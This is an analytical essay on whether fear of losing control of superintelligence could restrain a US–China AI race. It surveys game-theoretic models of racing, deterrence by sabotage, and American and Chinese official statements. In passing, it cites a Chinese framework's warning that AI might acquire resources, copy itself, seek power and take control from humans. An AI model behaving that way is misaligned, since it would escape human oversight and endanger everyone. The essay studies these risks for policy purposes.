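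A rival's fear gives the leading state no reason to stop except the trouble the rival might cause. Even so, Delaney suggests that an American government yielding to Chinese threats could say it was slowing down because of its own safety worries, which would make the retreat easier to defend at home. A government that really had those worries could slow down without any threat.

Restraint based only on fear of dominance would last as long as the leader's project remained open to attack, so its supporters have to ask the leader to stay vulnerable. For the United States, Delaney says, this could involve putting data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people, and forgoing the highest level of cybersecurity so that rivals could monitor and disrupt the work. A leader confident of controlling its own system would have little reason to agree. Frelinger and Mueller (2026),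 in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, recommend making the AI ecosystem more resilient, partly to avoid disrupting American progress. Wildeford and Delaney describe a harsher option, in which the United States would harden its data centres, conceal its progress and commit in advance to massive retaliation for any attack.

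## The case that shared fear restrains states without threats

A government that expects to lose control of its own superintelligence has a reason to stop even if nobody threatens it. If its rival expects the same, neither wants to go ahead, and each mainly needs to know that the other is holding back. On this view, distrust keeps the United States and China racing, and threats of sabotage may only add to it.

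People who think a shared fear of losing control can restrain states describe the AI race as a trust dilemma, a game in which each side prefers to hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears the other will race. People who think a race is inevitable usually describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, though both would prefer joint restraint to both racing.

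### Why a race could defeat its own purpose

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from two beliefs held by advocates of an American race to superintelligence. The first is that superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. The second is that governments understand this and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not defend either belief, but they argue that anyone who holds both should expect a race to be extremely dangerous, for three reasons.

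The first is war, because a rival that feared domination might attack the project. The racing state could avoid this only if the rival had not noticed the importance of superintelligence, if the project stayed secret, or if the rival expected to win the race itself. None of these helps the case for racing. A rival that has not noticed isn't racing, so the state need not race to beat it. Energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers would reveal a project of this size. And a rival that expects to win must be so close behind that the leader has no time for safety.

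The second reason is loss of control. Katzke and Futerman think a decisive advantage would make it both more likely and more damaging. A state could get far enough ahead only through a very rapid jump in capabilities, because rivals would keep up or intervene if progress were slow. Such a jump would leave little time to develop methods of control, and methods that worked on one generation of AI might fail on the next.

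Their last reason applies even if the builder keeps control. The few people in charge of a superintelligence would have the same overwhelming advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier. An American project could then destroy the democracy it was supposed to protect. This argument is aimed at Americans and might trouble China's leaders less, although any of them who expected to be outside the controlling group would have cause to worry.

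The argument is a good reply to someone like Aschenbrenner, who holds both beliefs, but it has less force against a government that expects gradual progress and a moderate advantage. It also supports restraint without threats less than it seems to, because the first danger is an attack by the rival. A state that holds back because it fears an attack is being deterred, much as MAIM's proponents intend. Katzke and Futerman suggest that the prospect of such a conflict may be "enforcement enough" for a treaty. The other two dangers would restrain a state that nobody threatened only if they outweighed the gains from winning, and Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely a loss of control is.

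### How much trust restraint would need

Katzke and Futerman illustrate the trust dilemma with invented payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Each state therefore does best by matching its rival, and it gains much more from matching restraint (10 instead of 2) than from matching a race (1 instead of 0).

With these payoffs, a state needs very little trust in its rival to hold back. If it puts the chance that its rival holds back at p, it can expect 10p from holding back and 2p + (1 − p) from racing, so it should hold back whenever p is above one in nine. If joint restraint were worth only 3, p would have to be above one half. This is the basis for the paper's claim that inspections could be far from perfect and still suffice. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National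 Security* (2025), a shorter version of the argument, gives the general rule that the worse a race would be, the more uncertainty about the other side each state can tolerate.

In another of Katzke and Futerman's examples, fear of losing control does not stop Washington from building superintelligence. Washington sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control if it builds, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build if Washington does not. It considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, so it builds, because 10 per cent is the smaller risk. It would hold back only if it were more than 90 per cent sure that China would too.

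The required confidence differs so much because the payoffs in the first example make any race a disaster, whether through war, ruin or tyranny at home, while the second includes only a moderate risk of losing control. If that moderate risk were a government's only reason for restraint, it would need strong evidence about its rival before holding back.

That evidence is hard to get. Katzke and Futerman cite work by Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to prove compliance often expose military secrets. The problem is smallest when inspectors can easily tell the forbidden activity from civilian work and the economy does not depend on it. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project meets both conditions, because it would need the largest data centres and nobody yet relies on superintelligence. They accept that spreading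 the training across many sites, or finding much more efficient algorithms, would make the project harder to spot.

The first condition looks doubtful. The companies most likely to build superintelligence train their most capable systems as commercial products, and they use AI in their own research every day. An inspector would have to recognise when ordinary commercial research became an intelligence recursion. Abecassis raised this difficulty as an objection to threats of sabotage, and it is just as serious for restraint based on trust.

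AI Frontiers recommends that Washington and Beijing hold talks to develop a shared view of the dangers and ways to check on each other. But it also calls for the American president to force China into those talks by taking a strong stand against any attempt to build superintelligence, so its case for cooperation relies on pressure as well as trust.

### Reassurance and resilience

Michael Mazarr also wants to replace threats of sabotage with mutual restraint, but of a different kind. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, he proposes a Resilient Equilibrium in which the United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. They would support the promise by being open about their intentions, and might cooperate against dangers that worry both, such as terrorists using AI to make biological weapons. Washington would also avoid using new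 AI capabilities in ways that suggested it wanted to subjugate others.

The rest of the plan is meant to make each side confident enough to keep its promise. Better intelligence would show how fast the other side was advancing and warn of AI systems slipping out of control. Continued investment would keep the United States from falling decisively behind. Mazarr considers resilience most important, which includes dispersing and hardening data centres, much stronger cybersecurity, preparing society to keep functioning during disruption, and research on alignment and control.

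States following this plan would not attack a rival's project but would keep building their own. Frelinger and Mueller similarly do not try to restrict the pace of AI progress. Mazarr's plan also still includes a threat, because he wants each side to be able to retaliate against anyone who attacks its AI. He regards this as the real lesson of the Cold War.

Delaney's objection that nothing would bind a state once it had a decisive strategic advantage applies to promises not to abuse AI. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) consider how the United States could assure its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They also warn that the people who made the promise could leave office, or change their minds once dominance came within reach.

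Patell and Guest think reassurance is more feasible if the rival is unsure that a decisive advantage is possible, that America will gain one, or that America would use it to destroy others. A modest increase in the rival's confidence might then be enough to prevent a war, and the promise would have to last only until the rival caught up. Mazarr expects roughly these conditions because he thinks superintelligence will arrive gradually and unevenly. If he is wrong, the promises would be hard to believe when they are most needed. His plan would also do little to stop either side from building a system it could not control, except through whatever the plan's alignment research achieved.

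### A model of how much fear is enough

Roussel and colleagues use game theory to work out how bad ruin must look to states before they hold back of their own accord. In their model, two states, a leader and a laggard, each choose once whether to race or "pause", without knowing the other's choice. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 per cent chance of losing control and ruining both states, but there is no such risk if a pausing state wins.

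The word "pause" is misleading, as is "moratorium" in the paper's title. In the formulas, a state that pauses keeps developing superintelligence, but slowly and safely, and one of the two states always builds it even if both pause. The comparison is therefore between a reckless contest and a careful one. "Holding back" in this model means competing carefully, whereas Katzke and Futerman mean that nobody builds superintelligence at all.

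A state gets 1 for a safe win, 1 − W for a safe loss and −C for ruin. The other quantities are:

- W, the winner's advantage, which runs from 0 (the loser does just as well) to 1 (the winner takes everything);
- C, the cost of ruin;
- Δ, the state's lead in capability, which is negative for the laggard;
- σ, the uncertainty about who will win;
- s = 0.85, the chance that a racing state keeps control if it wins.

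If both states make the same choice, a state's chance of winning is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Δ/σ))

A state that races while its rival holds back gets a boost, B = (1 − s)/σ. It follows that a state will hold back if its rival does when

C ≥ [W / (1 − s)] × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

and will hold back even if its rival races when

C ≥ [sW / (1 − s)] × (e^B − 1) × (1 − P) − 1

One plotted case has W = 1 and σ = 0.1, which makes B = 1.5. If the two states are evenly matched, P is one half and the first threshold is 6.67 × 0.777 × 0.5 − 1, or 1.59. The second threshold is 8.86.

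The thresholds differ because holding back reduces the risk of ruin more when the rival is careful than when it is racing. Against a careful rival, a state that holds back gives up the chance to raise its odds of winning from 50 to 82 per cent, but it avoids creating a risk of ruin where none existed. If the rival is already racing, holding back cuts the state's chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent and lowers the chance of ruin only from 15 to about 12 per cent, because the rival will probably win anyway. Ruin has to be very bad for that small reduction in risk to justify the lower chance of winning.

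The result is different if one state is clearly ahead. With a lead of 0.3, the leader has a 95 per cent chance of winning when both make the same choice. Racing would add little to that chance and would bring a 15 per cent risk of spoiling the victory, so the leader holds back whatever its rival does, even if C is zero. The laggard can raise its chance of winning from 5 to 18 per cent by racing, and it races as long as C is below 3.93.

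| Cost of ruin (C) | Evenly matched states | Leader ahead by 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1.59 | Both race | Only the laggard races |
| 1.59 to 3.93 | Coordination problem | Only the laggard races |
| 3.93 to 8.86 | Coordination problem | Both hold back |
| Above 8.86 | Both hold back | Both hold back |

Roussel and colleagues call these outcomes Preemption (both race), Trust (the coordination problem), Subversion (only the laggard races) and Safe Harmony (both hold back). Only Safe Harmony fully supports the claim that fear alone is enough to restrain states. In Trust, it is stable for both states to hold back, but also for both to race, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do.

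The payoffs also imply that the more a state fears losing control, the less sure it needs to be that its rival will hold back. For evenly matched states at C = 2, holding back is the better choice only if the chance that the rival does the same is above 79 per cent. This threshold falls to 48 per cent at C = 3, 20 per cent at C = 5 and 3 per cent at C = 8. Fear can therefore replace much of the need for verification, as Katzke and Futerman claim, but a state that is only just afraid enough to prefer joint restraint still needs to be nearly certain of its rival.

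A threat of sabotage could help where shared fear is not enough. A leading state that was holding back might use such a threat to stop a laggard from overtaking it. Between equals, the threat might give each state more confidence that the other would not race alone.

### What the thresholds depend on

When W = 1, a safe loss is worth zero, so C measures how much worse ruin would be than defeat by a rival that stays in control. A government that considers the two equally bad has a C of zero and will race if it is evenly matched with its rival.

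Katzke and Futerman assume such a government, one concerned with survival that treats being at an enemy's mercy and human extinction as equally the worst case. They can still expect restraint because under their agreement nobody builds superintelligence and nobody is dominated. In the model, one state ends up dominating the other even when both hold back. If restraint meant that neither side built superintelligence, states that feared domination would probably find it more attractive than these thresholds suggest.

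The 15 per cent risk is Roussel and colleagues' judgement, and no survey directly supports it. They note that typical forecasts of human extinction are around 5 per cent, while an earlier survey put the combined chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes at 31 per cent. They chose a figure in between to represent a permanent loss of control and similar catastrophes. The researchers surveyed were not asked about a race between two governments, which could be more dangerous than AI development in general.

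Raising the assumed risk to 30 per cent lowers the first threshold for evenly matched states from 1.59 to 0.58, so joint restraint is easier to sustain. But it also raises the second threshold from 8.86 to about 21, so a state is much less willing to hold back alone. With a 5 per cent risk, the thresholds are 2.93 and 5.16. The second threshold rises with the risk because the model ties speed to danger, so a rival that accepts more risk is also harder to beat. In reality, some precautions might take little time, and some reckless shortcuts might gain little.

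The thresholds also depend heavily on the winner's advantage (W) and the uncertainty about who will win (σ). If W is 0.7 instead of 1, the thresholds for evenly matched states fall to 0.81 and 5.91. If σ is 0.2 instead of 0.1, they fall to 0.76 and 2.16. The paper describes σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in the formulas it only makes the winner harder to predict. The paper also gives no way to convert a lead in months into a value of Δ, so nobody can tell which column of the table describes the United States and China.

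Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, had already found a similar dividing line with a simpler model. In it, states choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one, and both suffer a shared loss if either accelerates. The game is a prisoner's dilemma if that loss is smaller than the advantage of being first multiplied by how much accelerating raises a state's chance of being first. Joint restraint becomes stable if the loss is larger.

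But in their model, no amount of fear will make a state hold back against a rival that accelerates. Once either state speeds up, both suffer the full shared harm, and the other cannot reduce that harm by being careful. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* relies on the same reasoning, and other models predict a race for related reasons. Roussel and colleagues get a different answer because they assume that a careful state might still win, and that its safe superintelligence would then end the danger. They acknowledge that the loser might later build its own superintelligence. Unilateral restraint would achieve much less if the loser did so recklessly and the careful winner could not stop it.

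### Repeated choices, more players and sabotage

Real governments can revise their decisions as AI develops. Abraham and colleagues also consider a version with many rounds, in which AGI might arrive in any round and states earn returns from lesser AI in the meantime. Each state can promise to stay at the baseline pace until the other accelerates, and then to accelerate permanently. These promises can sustain restraint if AGI is unlikely to arrive soon and if careful development yields higher returns than racing before AGI arrives.

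Both conditions could fail. Companies may earn more by releasing better systems sooner. As AGI comes closer, the threat to punish a cheater by racing later deters less, because the cheater may win before the punishment begins. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, which also drops the assumption of a single choice, states race up to the limit of what seems controllable.

Roussel and colleagues expect additional players to shrink the range of conditions under which states hold back. They also treat each state as a single actor, although they note that a president facing an election every four years may have different incentives from the country as a whole. A 2023 essay in Time similarly argued that most people may not care whether Meta beats Microsoft, but that researchers and investors seeking fame and fortune might care a great deal. Leaders who expected to gain personally from a race could accept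 a risk that would be irrational for the state.

The model also assumes that both states consider ruin equally bad, though rivals may well disagree about the danger. If they do, the more fearful state would have to decide how to respond to a rival that sees little reason to stop.

Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, presents a series of models in which the United States and China can interfere with each other's AI projects. In the simplest, cooperation would bring the highest economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other, whatever its rival does. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated moves and preemptive strikes makes the rivalry worse. Cooperation can become possible once Root adds cumulative risks such as misalignment, misuse and the spread of dangerous technology.

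That supports the idea that a shared danger can change what rivals want. It also suggests that states may still be tempted to take the actions they would have threatened, even when a model leaves threats out. Two states whose fear of losing control could restrain them might still sabotage each other if each doubted that the other was afraid.

### Whether the fear is growing

Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived harm from losing control of AI is growing. They cite a 2023 open letter, with more than 30,000 signatures, that called for a six-month pause on training the most powerful systems. They also cite a statement that year in which leading researchers and company heads compared the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. In American polls from 2023, 43 per cent of respondents were at least somewhat concerned that AI could cause human extinction, and 61 per cent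 thought it posed risks to humanity.

President Biden issued an executive order on AI safety in October 2023, and 28 countries signed the Bletchley Declaration on the risks of advanced AI the following month. Several countries then set up AI safety institutes. In October 2025, a public statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be built safely. In a poll by the organisation behind that statement, 64 per cent of Americans agreed that superintelligence should wait until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

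This shows that concern about AI became widespread and that governments took it up, but it is weaker evidence that the concern has kept growing. The polls used different questions and most date from the same year, so they do not establish a trend. Nearly all of them are American, while the model depends on both governments being afraid. President Trump revoked the Biden order in January 2025, and the White House's AI plan of July 2025 emphasised national leadership in AI.

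The evidence also does not measure C, which is how bad ruin would be compared with losing to a rival. The model holds the likelihood of ruin fixed at 15 per cent, but someone who tells a pollster that AI threatens humanity may think a catastrophe fairly likely, or unlikely but terrible. A government can declare that AI could be catastrophic without revealing how it would compare ruin with losing, and requiring companies to share safety test results is a much smaller sacrifice than giving up a chance of supremacy.

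The researchers are more cautious in *The Selfish Moratorium*, an essay from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven. They say that their model does not predict a pause, and that current investment and competitive rhetoric suggest the major powers still expect more gain than loss from racing. But in the model, states may invest heavily either because they do not fear ruin enough or because they would prefer joint restraint but do not trust each other. Reassurance alone could stop the race only in the second case, and the level of investment does not show which case applies.

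## The case that states will race despite the danger

Some writers expect the United States and China to race even if both governments fear losing control of superintelligence, for two main reasons. First, a state that drops out gives up its chance at benefits that go only to the winner, and it would still suffer the catastrophe if its rival lost control. Second, a state that thinks it is more careful than its rival may decide that winning is the safest option.

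### The first models of the race

Much of the later work builds on a simple model from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between 0 and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. That AI works as intended with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

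A team gets 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster and 1 − e if another team succeeds, where e is "enmity". If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, each of n teams chooses

s = μ / (en)

or full safety if that comes to more than 1. With two teams, μ = 1 and e = 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. With five teams it is 80 per cent. If two teams have an enmity of only 0.5, both take every precaution and the danger disappears. The outcome therefore depends heavily on how losing to a rival compares with ruin.

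More surprisingly, teams that know more about each other can be more dangerous. These are the chances of disaster that the formulas give for two teams:

| Importance of capability (μ) and enmity (e) | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| μ = 2, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| μ = 2, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| μ = 0.5, e = 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

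A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak and is careful if it is strong. When everyone's capability is public, the stronger team always wins, but it cuts corners on safety if the other is close behind. In all three rows, the race is safest when teams know no one's capability, including their own. More information generally makes the race more dangerous, but the last row shows an exception. When capability matters little and enmity is low, teams are safer if they know each other's capability than if they know only their own.

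Every team in the model is already racing, so teams can only learn how close the contest is. Inspectors could also show that a rival had stopped. The model leaves out that possibility, so it does not show that inspections would make a race between governments more dangerous.

### The suicide region

An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that artificial general intelligence (AGI) is unsafe, but each is more afraid of the other getting it first. A normal company would not build a product with a 50 per cent chance of exploding, but the article argues that states will accept such a risk because they share the danger of extinction while only the winner gains supremacy, and because they see certain defeat as worse than probable catastrophe.

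*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, by the finance researcher David Tan, models the decision mathematically. Two states are close to having AGI, and each must decide whether to deploy it before the other does. As before, q is the chance of ruin, C is the cost of ruin and V is the value of a safe win, which can now be any number. The cost of deploying is I.

A state that deploys first can expect

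(1 − q)V − qC − I

If its rival deploys first, the state gets no share of the prize but suffers the same ruin, so it can expect −qC. The ruin term is the same in both cases and cancels when the state compares them. It therefore prefers to go first whenever

V > I / (1 − q)

however terrible ruin would be. A state that had no rival to worry about would deploy only if it expected to gain overall, which requires

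V > (I + qC) / (1 − q)

The suicide region lies between these two thresholds. Suppose I = 10, q is 15 per cent and C = 100. A state will then rush to deploy first if a safe win is worth more than 11.8, but it should expect a loss from deploying unless the win is worth at least 29.4. If C rises to 1,000, the first threshold stays at 11.8 and the second rises to 188. Making ruin worse therefore leaves states just as willing to go first, and it widens the range of prizes for which they race at an expected loss.

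The formulas give a defeated state a payoff of 0 and a ruined one −C, so ruin is much worse than defeat, and the states race anyway. The result therefore doesn't depend on the Lowy Institute article's claim that states consider defeat worse than catastrophe. But it assumes that the rival will deploy if the state waits. Tan says the model describes a race already under way, in which the other side accelerates by default and nobody can deter it. Supporters of AI deterrence reject this assumption, because threatening sabotage is meant to stop the rival from going ahead.

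The cancellation also requires ruin to be equally likely whichever state goes first and whatever the other does, which may not be true. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with no close competitor takes more precautions, so a trailing state that drops back makes everyone safer, including itself. Roussel and colleagues also assume, in calculating their thresholds, that one state's caution reduces the overall danger. If it does, a state that fears ruin more has more reason to hold back.

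Tan expects that smaller AI disasters would not stop the race either, because the winner would still get the prize. But Abraham and colleagues suggest that minor accidents could cause a public backlash that stalls the country moving fastest, so racing would do less to improve a country's chance of winning. The backlash would probably matter more if the accident happened early enough for the public to react before anyone won.

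### Whether the race is a prisoner's dilemma

In the suicide region, the race is a trust dilemma. A state there expects to lose by deploying, so it would prefer that nobody deployed, and it races only because it expects its rival to. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, it would want to race even if it were sure that its rival would hold back.

The same example, with C = 100, shows where one game turns into the other. Assume that a state gets 0 if neither side deploys, and that each is equally likely to be first if both race:

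| Value of a safe win (V) | If the rival holds back | If the rival races | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 11.8 | Hold back | Hold back | No race |
| 11.8 to 29.4 (suicide region) | Hold back | Race | Trust dilemma |
| 29.4 to 47.1 | Race | Race | Prisoner's dilemma |
| Above 47.1 | Race | Race | Both expect to gain from a race |

The last boundary is where deploying becomes worthwhile for the two states together. It is higher than 29.4 because each state counts only its own losses from ruin, which are half of their joint losses.

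This allows a more hopeful reading of the finding that the suicide region grows as ruin gets worse. At C = 100, two states competing for a prize worth 50 both expect to gain from racing, so they have no reason to stop. At C = 1,000 they are in a trust dilemma, and an agreement to hold back would sustain itself once each was confident that the other would keep it. Tan is right that fear alone would not stop them if each was still convinced that the other was racing.

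If the cost of deploying is small enough to ignore, the prisoner's dilemma ends when

q > V / (V + C)

If ruin is as bad as a safe win is good, a state would rather hold back alongside its rival only if the chance of ruin is above 50 per cent. That threshold falls to 10 per cent if ruin is nine times as bad, and to 1 per cent if it is 99 times as bad. Anyone who calls the AI race a prisoner's dilemma therefore assumes that ruin is very unlikely, or that it is not much worse than a safe win is good.

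The severity of defeat does not affect this threshold, because a state cannot lose to a rival that is holding back. But the worse defeat would be, the surer a state must be that its rival will hold back too. Suppose that a safe win is worth 1, ruin is worth −10 and the chance of ruin is 15 per cent. If defeat is worth −1, a state should hold back when it is at least 57 per cent sure that its rival will. If defeat is worth −5, it needs to be 80 per cent sure. If ruin is then worth −20 instead of −10, the figure falls to 54 per cent. A government that dreads defeat may therefore race even though it would gladly accept a mutual halt it could rely on.

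### The RAND models

Abraham and colleagues at RAND draw a similar line between the two games, by comparing the advantage of accelerating with the shared cost, c. The first country to develop AGI gets A and the second gets B. Each has an even chance of being first if both move at the same pace, but a country that stays at the baseline pace while the other accelerates has a smaller chance, x. Accelerating alone therefore brings an expected gain of

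(0.5 − x)(A − B)

and joint restraint is stable only if c is larger than this.

For example, let A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.2 × 80 = 16, so the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared harm is 10 but not if it is 20. Raising the payoff for coming second from 20 to 60 would halve the gain to 8, and a shared harm of 10 would be enough to make restraint stable. Making defeat less painful can therefore have the same effect as increasing the fear of ruin.

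If the other country is already accelerating, accelerating too is still worth 16, however large c is. This is the cancellation that produces the suicide region. The two models differ because Abraham and colleagues' model starts before either side has committed, when fear can still affect the choice.

In the many-round version of the model, suppose the shared loss is 10 and each country commits to one pace until AGI arrives. If there is a 10 per cent chance of AGI in each round, joint restraint is stable when a country gains at least 0.67 more per round by being careful than by accelerating alone. If the chance is 50 per cent, it must gain at least 6 more. In a prisoner's dilemma, restraint therefore gets harder to sustain as AGI gets closer.

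Repeated rounds can help sustain restraint in that model, but they worsen the rivalry in Root's models, also written for RAND. Cooperation could become possible in those models once Root adds dangers that build up over time.

The cooperation Root has in mind supports nonproliferation, meaning efforts to keep dangerous AI from spreading. Two leading states could agree on that and still race each other. In the model by Abraham and colleagues, restraint means developing AGI at the baseline pace, and one of the countries always gets it. Neither result shows that fear would lead the United States and China to give up superintelligence altogether.

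### Changing what the winner and loser get

Tan thinks a voluntary pause would probably fail because it wouldn't change the payoffs. Monitoring would help at first. A leader that could see its rival was far behind could take its time and weigh the risk of ruin as if it had no competitor. But near the end of the race, monitoring might make things worse, because a laggard that saw the leader about to succeed could rush out an unsafe system.

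For this reason Tan recommends combining monitoring with an agreement to share the prize. In the example above, promising 37.5 per cent of it to the loser would remove the suicide region when C = 100, but at C = 1,000 the share would have to be about 48 per cent. Prize-sharing works by making defeat less frightening, so it fails if the laggard doesn't believe that the winner will share. Delaney's doubt that any promise could bind a state with a decisive strategic advantage is therefore a serious objection.

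Another option is to make whoever deploys AGI put up a deposit and lose it if the system has no independent safety certificate. To align states' incentives fully, the deposit would have to be twice the loss each state would suffer from ruin. Tan accepts that nobody could pay this, but argues that smaller deposits would still discourage reckless deployment. That may work for companies, which a government can regulate, but no authority could hold a deposit from Washington or Beijing without their consent.

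*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) tries to avoid this difficulty with a voluntary scheme funded by the gains from the race. The money would speed up safety research, which lowers the chance of ruin and so makes deployment worthwhile at a lower value of V. If safety research progresses quickly enough, this could eventually close the suicide region without anyone having to accept defeat.

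### Racing for the sake of safety

Fear of losing control can become a reason to race. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the greatest danger was a tight race in which democracies and authoritarian states rushed through an intelligence explosion, each too afraid of the other to be careful. He concluded that every month of American lead would matter for safety, and that the United States could use part of its lead for alignment work and set up an international safety regime from a position of strength.

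The model by Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support. When both teams' capabilities are public, the winner's level of safety equals its lead divided by e, the enmity between the teams, up to a maximum of 1. When enmity is at its maximum (e = 1), a lead of 0.3 allows a safety level of 0.3, and a lead of 0.6 allows 0.6. The leader can be careful because the other team would have to take too great a risk to catch up.

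Tan shows how the same reasoning could make a frightened state more eager to race. Suppose a state puts the chance of ruin at 15 per cent if it deploys first and 25 per cent if its rival does. Going first then lowers the chance of ruin by 10 percentage points. If the cost of ruin, C, is 100, that reduction is worth 10, which equals the whole cost of deploying. The state would go first even if victory brought it nothing else. Tan calls this extra incentive, which grows with C, the "saviour premium". Both states can feel it at once, although they cannot both be the safer one. Tan attributes this way of thinking to the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI, who have each justified competing by arguing that others would be less responsible.

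Rendall and colleagues doubt that a lead would improve safety much. Developing AGI is faster and easier without regard for safety, so a government trying to build up a lead has a reason to neglect the safety work that the lead is supposed to allow time for. A race would also take time and money away from alignment research and make it harder for the two countries to cooperate on it. The secrecy it encouraged would hamper public debate about the risks.

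Rendall and colleagues also see little sign that Washington would use its lead this way. The Trump administration says it wants "global AI dominance" but has shown little concern about alignment. In early 2025, it dismissed most federal employees working on AI, including some who worked on safety, as part of a drive to cut staff. Aschenbrenner's plan also requires that China either accept American terms or be disarmed without unacceptable losses, and Rendall and colleagues think this could be very difficult.

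They also question whether China is trying to beat the United States to superintelligence. If it is not, an American race for the sake of safety could create the close competitor that Aschenbrenner feared. The assumption behind the suicide region would then become true only because Washington acted on it. This objection loses its force if China joins the race for its own reasons.

Rendall and colleagues suggest that the United States could instead share what it learns about alignment. This would also reduce the saviour premium, because a state has less reason to rush ahead of a rival that it considers equally safe. But it would not reduce the fear of being dominated by a rival whose superintelligence works as intended.

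## What Washington and Beijing say and do about losing control

Fear of losing control can restrain the United States and China only if their leaders feel it. It depends on four beliefs: that superintelligence is possible, that it is near enough to affect decisions now, that it may escape human control, and that its escape would harm the country that built it. Officials seldom separate these beliefs, and many statements that sound like fear of superintelligence are about something else, such as criminals misusing today's AI.

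### American statements

The Trump administration set out its AI policy in July 2025 in *Winning the Race*, usually called the AI Action Plan. It describes a contest for global dominance and mostly concerns building data centres, removing regulation and exporting American technology. It also recommends research on controlling AI systems, because developers often cannot explain why a model gave a particular answer and so struggle to predict what it will do. According to the plan, this unpredictability makes AI hard to use in defence and other work where lives are at stake. It recommends that the government test mainly for cyberattacks, help with making weapons, and hidden flaws in foreign models. It does not discuss a superintelligence that its builder cannot stop.

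Vice President JD Vance came closer to discussing loss of control in a May 2025 interview with the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat. Vance had read *AI 2027*, a scenario in which racing China can end with AI systems wiping out humanity. Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might carry on and leave Americans at the mercy of Chinese AI. He took the danger seriously enough to discuss it, but still weighed it against Chinese dominance, much as the models of a suicide region assume.

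Trump has been more dismissive. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, published a letter urging the two countries to agree on a "speed limit" for AI development. Two days later Trump wrote on Truth Social, his social network, that the only guardrail America needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". The same post included the line "Whoever wins AI, wins!" According to *Trump and Xi not likely to agree to AI slowdown at meeting* (2026), he also called fears that AI will "take over" a "hoax".

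His later remarks were similar. On 22 September he told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*. On 24 September, before meeting Xi Jinping, he wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that "our guardrail is the DOJ" (the Department of Justice). Prosecutors can punish people and companies that misuse AI, but they could do nothing about a superintelligence that had already escaped human control.

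American officials now often say "super intelligence" or "SI", which is Trump's new name for AI (Stan 2026, *'Always under human control'*). An official who uses it may mean chatbots or military software, so the term is no evidence that the administration expects AI to far exceed human ability.

### Chinese statements

Chinese officials have written about loss of control for several years. In October 2023 the government's Global AI Governance Initiative called on developers to ensure that AI always remains under human control. A national standards committee went further in September 2024, warning in the first version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework that AI might in future acquire resources on its own, copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. The second version, published in September 2025 under the guidance of the country's internet regulator, made preventing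 loss of control a basic principle and described the danger as a threat to human survival and development.

No American document discussed here is as explicit. But the framework is guidance, not law, and it also lists many ordinary risks, such as data leaks and biased answers. It doesn't estimate how likely a loss of control is or when it might happen. A standards committee can list a danger even if no one in the leadership has decided to give anything up because of it.

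Xi has repeatedly said that AI must stay "always under human control". Roytburg observes that Xi's wording in Washington closely matched what speakers had told the UN Security Council the day before. But the phrase had been official policy since 2023, so its use in 2026 does not show that Beijing had become more worried.

It is also unclear what kind of control Xi means. In the Chinese readout (the government's official account) of the September talks, which Stan quotes, the phrase follows a proposal to prevent the "misuse and abuse" of AI, which are dangers from people. In military affairs, human control could mean that an officer has to approve a strike. In the week of Trump's post, Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, called for more government oversight on the grounds that AI directly threatened the Communist Party's control. Both a superintelligence that nobody could stop and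 a chatbot that helped dissidents would threaten that control.

On the day of Trump's post, the Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would hamper global AI governance, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). Yicai's *外交部：散播各种威胁叙事 只会干扰人工智能全球治理进程* (2026) records that he was answering a question about American companies calling China's AI development a threat to the United States, and that he criticised people who spread "threat narratives" of all kinds. This Chinese version suggests he was objecting chiefly to the portrayal of China as the danger, though some American coverage took his remarks as a dismissal of the new alarm about AI safety. His answer therefore reveals little about whether Beijing fears losing control.

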